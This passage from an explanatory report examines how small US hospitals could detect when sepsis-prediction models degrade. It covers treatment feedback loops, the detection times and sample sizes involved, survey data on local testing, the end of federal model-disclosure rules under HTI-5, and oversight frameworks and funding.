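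The way clinicians respond to a sepsis alert can make the model look less or more accurate than it is. Early antibiotics may prevent organ failure, so a correct alert looks like a false alarm. An alert can also prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that count toward the Sepsis-3 criteria, so a patient without sepsis can appear to have had it.

Retraining on these records can make the model worse. In the example, the record now includes 15 patients who had the warning signs but whose blood pressure never fell. A retrained model would underestimate the danger of these signs, and it might stop flagging the patients who most need treatment. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation of 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston, which found that retraining could help at first and then make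 a model worse.

The same study found that one model can spoil the data for another. Many hospitals have both a sepsis alert and a deterioration alert. If the sepsis alert prompts treatment that saves a patient whom the deterioration alert had also flagged, the deterioration alert will look like a false alarm.

A bad model can also look accurate because its predictions influence care. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with failing lungs. The hospital has a rule against offering ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The patient dies without it, which seems to confirm the prediction, and a model retrained on such cases would predict an even lower chance. A small hospital could create the same loop by using predicted survival to decide which patients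 to transfer.

### What would it take to correct the record?

The cleanest solution is to hide the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on an alert, hiding it may put those patients at risk. A small hospital would also collect data very slowly. If it had 90 sepsis cases a year and hid the alert for a tenth of patients, it could measure accuracy on only about nine cases a year.

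A hospital could instead measure accuracy only on patients who received no treatment. But doctors treat the patients who look sickest, so the untreated ones mostly have low scores. Feng (2022) warns that this can make a monitoring system report a decline that hasn't happened.

Adding treatment to the model as another input can make its predictions worse. Doctors treat sicker patients, so a model usually learns to associate treatment with high risk. It then predicts a higher risk for the patients whose treatment is about to prevent the outcome.

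Tracking patients' outcomes, such as deaths from sepsis, doesn't show which alerts were right, or why outcomes changed or stayed the same. Deaths may stay level because the model is poor, staff ignore it or the treatment doesn't work, and they may fall because winter has ended.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alert prevented and adding them back. In the example, if treatment lowers a patient's risk by 15 percentage points on average, and the alert led to treatment for an extra 10% of all patients, then it prevented the outcome in 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of patients, or 15 of the 1,000. Adding these to the 15 recorded cases among flagged patients gives 30, which brings the PPV back to 30%.

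In simulations, this method recovered the model's true sensitivity, specificity and PPV. But a 25-bed hospital couldn't use it yet. It needs a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works, which is hard to get from ordinary records. It also assumes one prediction per patient, while Epic's sepsis model makes one every 15 minutes.

If a model affects care only through its alerts, it does not change the treatment of unflagged patients. The share of these patients who stay well therefore needs no correction for the model's effect on treatment. A rise in sepsis among them is a useful warning that the model may have got worse, though a general rise in sepsis would also cause it.

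### How soon would a small hospital see a problem?

The critical access hospital in the earlier examples has 10,000 visits, 2,054 alerts and 90 sepsis cases a year. The table roughly estimates how long the hospital would need for a good chance of noticing each problem.

| What the hospital watches | Problem | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Results stop arriving for a test normally done in 10% of visits | 2 days |
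| Number of alerts | A rise of 43%, as in the 24 hospitals | 8 days |
| Staff response | The share of alerts that staff answer falls from 50% to 30% | 8 days |
| Calibration | The model starts to predict twice as many cases as occur | 2 months |
| Sensitivity | A fall from 80% to 60% | 5 months |
| Sensitivity | A fall from 80% to 70% | 18 months |

Detection is fast in the first row because every visit provides evidence. The hospital would have about 55 visits in two days. If each visit normally had a 10% chance of including the test, the chance that none of them included it would be 0.9⁵⁵, or about 0.3%.

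Sensitivity is slow because only sepsis cases provide evidence. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, with a 2.5% risk of a false warning, the hospital needs this many cases:

[(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 36

At 90 cases a year, that takes five months. The University of Michigan, which had 1,345 cases in four months in the study of version 2, would need about three days.

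Even these figures are optimistic. They leave out the time it takes to confirm cases from charts, and they depend on the hospital knowing that the model's sensitivity there started at 80%. Frequent checks also produce more false warnings. A weekly check with a 2.5% risk of a false warning would produce about one a year for each measure.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a "canary", such as survival at 5 days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. This helps when detection is slow because the outcome takes time to occur, but it does little for a small hospital with a sepsis alert, where detection is slow because there are too few cases.

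A small hospital should check its inputs and alerts every day or week, and review all its sepsis cases once or twice a year. The frequent checks can miss a problem, since sensitivity can fall without any change in the number of alerts. But they would catch a broken feed, a wrong unit or a threshold that no longer suits the model, all of which the hospital or the vendor can fix. If the vendor allows it, the hospital can also run the model on the same stored patient records before and after an update. Any difference in the scores must come from the update, and the test needs no new cases.

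### How often has monitoring led to a correction?

Nobody seems to know how a hospital would notice that a model had got worse. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 for research on clinical AI after development and found 18 studies, only a few of which followed a model in live use. The studies came from six countries, most of them rich, and focused heavily on radiology. None was a trial of whether monitoring improves care.

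The review names six studies that linked monitoring to some way of correcting the model, but it does not report how often models were corrected. Some of the six had no live alert to correct. For example, *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) monitored a model that predicts blood culture results in emergency patients. According to the review, clinicians did not see the output, and performance stayed stable. The clearest correction was in imaging, where a team changed the rules for routing images to the software and replaced a model.

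### Who does the work?

IHI, a US health care quality nonprofit, describes organizations that assign a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional to each model. It adds that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for thorough monitoring. The smallest hospitals in the CDC's sepsis survey had far less data support than the largest.

In *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, Wang and Wang (2026) reviewed what happens to this work after launch, with poorly funded Chinese hospitals in mind. The main reports covered 12 deployments of AI for tasks such as writing notes and scheduling, not sepsis alerts. The work often moved to other people instead of disappearing. Wang and Wang also cite interviews in which 21 experts described a "responsibility vacuum", with patchy and undervalued monitoring.

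None of the sources gave the full cost of monitoring. The Chinese reports came from large, specialized hospitals, so Wang and Wang could not say whether a poorer hospital could afford monitoring.

UW Health in Wisconsin uses AI to draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients. After a change to a template, the accuracy of diagnosis coding in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. UW Health caught the drop through its monitoring, then redesigned the template and retrained users. Employees of the AI vendor helped write the report on this case, so it is the closest published example of monitoring with a vendor's involvement. UW Health is a large system, though, with dashboards and weekly reviews.

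There appear to be no published results from a shared or vendor-run service that monitors sepsis models for small hospitals. By pooling cases, ten hospitals with 90 cases each a year would collect in about two weeks the 36 needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%. Pooling would work well for a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad vendor update, but each hospital would still have to watch its own inputs and alerts.

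A hospital that finds a serious problem also needs to be able to turn the model off. Wang and Wang found only one detailed account of a hospital permanently retiring such a system, a chatbot at a government hospital in Southeast Asia. The hospital launched it in December 2023 and closed it in February 2025, because few people used it and it overlapped with other systems. Staff could return to those systems, but a small hospital that dropped its older sepsis screening when it bought a model would not have that option.

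## Which hospitals check their models, and what do rules and frameworks ask of them?

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they have tested them on local data, but critical access and independent hospitals say so less often. No federal rule specifically requires a hospital to test an alert's accuracy on its own patients. From December 28, 2026, federal rules will stop requiring makers of EHR software to tell hospitals how they tested their predictive tools.

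### What hospitals report about testing

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly IT survey. It goes to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the person who knows most about the hospital's IT fills it in. Among nonfederal acute care hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. ONC, the federal office that sets certification rules for EHR software, analyzed the answers in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025).

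Hospitals that used predictive models estimated what share of those models had been evaluated on data from "your hospital or health system". They gave separate answers for accuracy, bias and, in 2024 only, monitoring after launch. The choices were "all", "most", "some", "few", "none" and "don't know". The last four columns of the table show the share of these hospitals that answered "all" or "most".

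| | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical access hospitals | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All other hospitals | 80% | 63% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Independent hospitals | 37% | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Hospitals using the leading EHR | 90% | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
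| Hospitals using another EHR | 50% | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

In 2023, the share of critical access hospitals that checked their models for accuracy was four percentage points lower than the share of other hospitals. The gap grew to 15 points in 2024 because the share rose only among the other hospitals.

Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter more than size in whether hospitals check their models. In 2024, the share that checked accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds than among larger ones, and 35 points lower among independent hospitals than among system members. The figure for independent hospitals is rough because only about 170 of those in the sample used predictive AI. That gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so their apparent decline from 44% to 41% could easily be chance.

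Low adoption offsets some of this gap. Half of critical access hospitals used predictive AI, and 41% of those did not report testing most of their models, or about 20% of all critical access hospitals. The same calculation gives 21% for other hospitals, 22% for independent hospitals and 21% for system members. Critical access hospitals were therefore less likely to use predictive AI, but no more likely than other hospitals to use it without reporting that they had tested most of their models.

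Very few hospitals reported doing no testing. When asked how many of their models they tested for accuracy, 71% answered "all" or "most", 11% "some" or "few", and 15% "don't know", which leaves about 3% for "none". An IT chief who answered "don't know" may work in a hospital system where another team tests the models, or at a hospital where no one tests them.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* used the same 2024 survey but found that 66% of hospitals using models, rather than 71%, had tested all or most of them for accuracy. Its count included hospitals whose models ran outside the EHR, which probably explains the difference. It also found that most of these hospitals did either all three kinds of checking for most or all of their models (47%) or none of the three to that extent (33%).

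An earlier analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues covered 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of them used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Well-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them. Nong worries that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that developers designed for different patients. ONC's figures are consistent with this concern, as 90% of the critical access hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their EHR vendor.

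The newest survey, from 2025, had a 55% response rate. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI and, in its main table, that 69% used predictive AI. The predictive AI figure was 71% the year before, but the difference doesn't show that use fell, because the question and the handling of "don't know" answers both changed. The 2024 question covered only models that displayed their output in the EHR or in an app launched from it, while the 2025 question also covered AI outside the EHR. ONC dropped "don't know" answers from the 2024 figure, and the 2025 study counted those hospitals as not using AI.

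Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025, after the researchers adjusted for system membership, EHR vendor and other differences. System members were 24 percentage points more likely to use it than independent hospitals. The 2025 study has no results on testing, so the most recent testing figures are from 2024.

### What these answers can't show

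The question's most important weakness is the phrase "your hospital or health system". A critical access hospital can truthfully answer "all" if its parent system tested every model on the system's combined patients. Such a test can reveal very little about a small hospital that supplies few of the cases. The gap between 41% and 76% therefore probably overstates how much more hospitals in health systems know about how a model works on their own patients.

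Each answer also covers all of a hospital's predictive models together. A hospital with five models that has tested the ones for billing, scheduling, falls and readmission, but not its sepsis alert, would answer "most". A hospital that checked 15 sepsis cases would give the same answer as one that checked 1,500, and the answers wouldn't show what either hospital found or whether it changed anything.

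Many hospitals did not answer the survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that those hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. Analysts give extra weight to the small hospitals that did respond, but this corrects the estimates only if those hospitals resemble the ones that didn't. A hospital without the staff to fill in a survey may also lack the staff to test a model, in which case the true rates of testing are lower than the survey estimates.

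Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A jump this large in one year may partly reflect how people filled in the survey. But a hospital that doesn't know who developed its model can't ask the developer how it works.

### Who has to do what?

Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, describe US oversight as a set of agencies that each regulate one part of the problem, with none responsible for a model from development to retirement. These are the main rules and guidance as of December 2026, with the European Union's law for comparison:

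| Rule or guidance | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal certification rules for EHR software (until December 28, 2026) | Software makers | Give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, and manage the tool's risks |
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Hospitals that receive federal money, including Medicare payments | Make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination |
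| Medical device law | Manufacturers | Get FDA authorization for software that counts as a device, unless it is exempt |
| Medical device law | Hospitals | Report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance (voluntary) | Hospitals that choose to follow it | Set up oversight, assess risk and bias, monitor tools, report safety events and train staff |
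| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Hospitals in the EU | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents |

None of the US entries tells a hospital to find out how many sepsis cases its alert misses.

### The end of the federal model label

Since January 2025, hospital staff have been able to look up who built and paid for a predictive tool in certified EHR software, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. A rule called HTI-1 required the software's developers to provide this information. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that this requirement covered any predictive tool a developer supplied as part of a certified product. It therefore covered a sepsis model that came with the EHR, but not one that a hospital bought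 elsewhere and connected itself.

ONC finalized a rule called HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents it as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, the rule ends the duties to disclose the 31 items and to manage risks. ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. HTI-5 also removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, and the government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

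A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. ONC is probably right that a nurse on a night shift doesn't read a page about training data, but some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software. Nonalgorithmic makes the same argument and adds that a hospital could later use the label to compare the vendor's promises with the results.

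The label gave a 25-bed hospital the same information a large hospital system got, at no charge, though it could not replace a local test. Vendors must provide this information until December 28, so hospitals should save a copy of what their vendors currently provide. After that, a hospital will have to negotiate for it in its contract, and a 25-bed hospital has very little leverage over a national software company.

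### What do the other rules leave out?

The nondiscrimination rule makes hospitals directly responsible for complying. It has applied to decision tools since May 2025, whether they use AI or a paper chart. When the health department issued the rule, it said it would consider a hospital's size and resources when judging whether the hospital had made reasonable efforts, so it doesn't expect a critical access hospital to do as much as an academic center.

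The rule prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability. It doesn't cover discrimination based on living in a rural area or being poor, so a model could work badly for every patient at a rural hospital without violating it. The rule also requires hospitals to know which traits a tool uses, and this will be harder to find out once vendors no longer have to publish information about their tools.

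By law, software for clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions: it does not analyze images or signals, it displays or analyzes medical information, it supports a clinician's decision, and it lets the clinician independently review the reasons for its recommendation. In 2022 guidance, the FDA listed software that issues alerts for a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, as an example of a device. The agency loosened parts of that guidance in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the decision tools in EHR software fall outside the FDA's device review, and it regards the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal protection left for those tools.

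A hospital can't assume that the FDA has reviewed its alert, but it can email the vendor to ask for the authorization number. Even if the FDA has authorized the alert, the manufacturer may have tested it only at large hospitals.

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits many US hospitals, published its guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance is not an accreditation standard, so a hospital can't lose accreditation for ignoring it. Many critical access hospitals rely on state inspections instead of Joint Commission accreditation, so they have even less reason to follow the guidance.

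State laws add further duties. Conteh and colleagues describe California's privacy and transparency laws as among the strictest, and say that institutions there should inform patients when they use AI-assisted diagnostic tools. Disclosure might help a patient ask questions, but the hospital doesn't learn from it whether the tool works.

The EU's AI Act is closer to what a small hospital needs. A hospital must monitor the system and make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data requirement would arguably cover some of the blank fields and wrong units that can spoil a model's scores. Proving that the model is accurate remains mainly the manufacturer's job. These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying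 them until August 2028.

### Is the vendor or the hospital responsible?

In late 2026, the American Medical Association published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, AI developers and health care organizations and argues that each should answer for its own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). That leaves open who should test a model at a hospital that can't do it alone.

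Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local testing instead of leaving validation to the buyer. In 2024, Epic released seismometer, a free, open-source package for this purpose. It saves a hospital from writing its own analysis, but someone still has to install it, define the outcome and understand the results.

Nonalgorithmic predicts that hospitals will have to keep checking predictive tools after launch, since no federal rule will require developers to do so. It recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase agreements and require them again with every update.

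It also advises them to record which alerts staff override, and gives an example from Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Because the program kept records, we know that clinicians reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. A hospital could keep the same kind of log for sepsis alerts, though they are very different from treatment requests.

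Vendors and hospitals could sensibly divide the work according to what each can observe. The vendor can pool results from hundreds of hospitals, test each update before release and report accuracy separately for hospitals with 25 beds or fewer. Only the hospital can check whether its laboratory has a technician at night or whether its nurses record oxygen treatment in free-text notes. The hospital must also decide how many alerts its staff can answer.

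*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses the term "unclaimed decision" for an important choice that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying. The choice of alert threshold may become one. If a hospital keeps the vendor's suggested number, the vendor can say that the hospital chose it, and the hospital can say that it followed the vendor's advice.

In ONC's 2024 figures, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models. Dedicated committees were the most common (66%) and IT staff the least common (41%). Shared accountability may make evaluation more thorough, but it may also leave models unchecked if each group assumes that another is checking them.

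### Three frameworks at a 25-bed hospital

Researchers have proposed many frameworks for overseeing clinical AI. Conteh and colleagues based theirs on a review of 22 studies and of US regulation. Bielick and colleagues propose five principles for evaluating a model where a hospital will use it. Liu and Liu focus more on who has the right to decide how a hospital uses a model, and they include a version for smaller organizations. The staffing needs and fit in this table are estimates.

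| | Main tasks | People needed | Fit with a 25-bed hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conteh and colleagues | Validate before launch, monitor afterward, disclose how the model works, check it for unequal results, assign accountability, and scale oversight to the organization | Data analyst, clinical lead, IT support | Can assign accountability and watch inputs and alerts. Has too few cases to compare groups of patients |
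| Bielick and colleagues | Test locally and for the specific task, keep retesting, be open about value judgments, and share decisions with the community | Data analyst, clinicians, community members with real authority | A local test can detect only serious failures. An existing hospital board could represent the community |
| Liu and Liu | Make the model's use visible, consult the people affected before fixing the terms, and name someone outside the project who can trigger a review | A manager and an existing board or committee | Feasible within normal meetings, but doesn't measure accuracy |

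Liu and Liu's framework is the easiest for a small hospital to carry out. They suggest that smaller organizations use existing advisory bodies, a few targeted interviews, shared regional resources and standard documents. A critical access hospital could post a notice about its sepsis alert, discuss its threshold with nurses and the board, and give one board member the power to demand a review if, for example, staff ignore more than half of the alerts.

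All of this could go well even if the model missed most sepsis cases. The frameworks that would detect such a failure require data analysis, which is hard for a hospital with no data support. Liu and Liu's approach is therefore a supplement to testing, and they say their proposals still need evaluation.

A basic version of all three would take about 72 hours a year, or nearly two weeks of one person's working time. Reviewing the charts of 90 sepsis cases takes about 30 hours, a half-hour check of inputs and alerts every week takes 26, and a one-hour meeting of four people every three months takes 16. The total excludes the time nurses spend answering alerts.

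This seems manageable for one model, but few hospitals have only one. In the 2025 survey, hospitals using predictive AI reported an average of five kinds of use. At 72 hours each, five models would take 360 hours, or nine 40-hour weeks. A small hospital can't check every model this thoroughly and shouldn't try to. Liu and Liu argue that oversight should increase with the clinical stakes and with how hard a decision is to reverse. By that standard, the sepsis alert should get most of the 72 hours, and a model that predicts missed appointments needs perhaps one afternoon a year.

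Large hospitals don't always have a formal process either. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites interviews at academic medical centers that found three types of oversight: well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. The paper proposes tiers that an organization can use to assess its current oversight and set a realistic target. Tiers suit a small hospital better than a single standard, as long as the lowest tier includes a test for serious failure.

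### What help can a small hospital get?

The largest source of money is the Rural Health Transformation Program, which Congress created in 2025. It gives states $50 billion over five years, half of it divided equally among states with approved plans. The law lets states spend the money on training and technical help with new technology in rural hospitals, and names AI as an example. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* suggests the program could help critical access hospitals build the capacity to use AI.

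Whether the money helps hospitals check their models depends on how each state spends it. Buying software uses up a grant quickly and is easy to report as progress, while checking the software costs money every year, including after the program ends. A state could get more from hiring a few analysts to serve all of its critical access hospitals. At 72 hours per alert, an analyst who spent 1,400 hours a year on this work could check one alert at each of about 19 hospitals, although nurses and doctors at each hospital would still have to do some of the work.

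The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration of health systems and other organizations, publishes guidance on choosing, testing and monitoring AI. It also runs a practice network that supports organizations with fewer resources. This support suits a hospital that has a model but no data scientist, because the difficult questions are often practical, such as which field holds the oxygen reading. But a program that works closely with each site can help only a limited number at a time, and more than 1,300 US hospitals have critical access status.

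Shared assessments could reach more small hospitals. Bielick and colleagues suggest networks in which similar hospitals pool their test data, and Liu and Liu say that independent assurance laboratories could provide evidence on a model's accuracy, safety and fairness. An assessment of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at 30 critical access hospitals would be more useful to a 31st than any existing study, though that hospital would still need a short test of its own.

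Hospitals and professional groups have asked the government for this kind of support. In June 2026, federal health officials said the health care sector wanted help evaluating AI tools and overseeing their use (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). AMIA, the US association for medical informatics, asked for shared test datasets, evaluation frameworks, and toolkits for validation and monitoring. Four months later, ONC finalized the rule that removes vendors' disclosure duty.

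### Could strict local duties keep useful tools out?

Some people worry that strict testing rules would hurt the patients they are meant to protect. Bielick and colleagues, who favor local testing, accept that it requires money and expertise that small hospitals often lack, and that it may be statistically impossible for rare conditions. If the law required full local validation before launch, large hospitals would pay for it, but small ones might go without the tool.

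At the critical access hospital in the earlier examples, the alert might speed up treatment for about 16 patients a year. A rule that required the hospital to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points before launch would delay the alert by about 2.7 years, and about 44 patients would miss out on faster treatment in that time. This assumes that the model works there and that staff have time to respond. If either assumption is wrong, patients lose nothing from the delay, and it saves the nurses about 340 hours a year.

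Bielick and colleagues argue instead that if a community hospital can't afford local testing, we should question whether it should use the model at all, and that vendors and governments should make testing affordable. That standard is reasonable for a model with no good evidence from similar hospitals, but it is too strict for one that has worked at many of them, because the patients that testing is meant to protect would lose the model's benefits.

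A lighter requirement would avoid most of the conflict. By the same estimate, only about three patients would miss out on faster treatment during the two-month check of the first 15 sepsis cases. A rule could require this short check from the hospital and the more precise measurements from the vendor, which has access to far more cases.

There is also little sign that testing duties keep predictive AI out of small hospitals today. Half of critical access hospitals were not using it in 2024, when no federal rule specifically required them to test it and the vendors' disclosure duty had not yet begun. In the 2025 survey, the strongest predictors of adoption were belonging to a hospital system and using Epic's software, and hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to have it. Loosening the rules for developers does not directly change any of these factors, although ONC expects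 more competition to give hospitals more choice.
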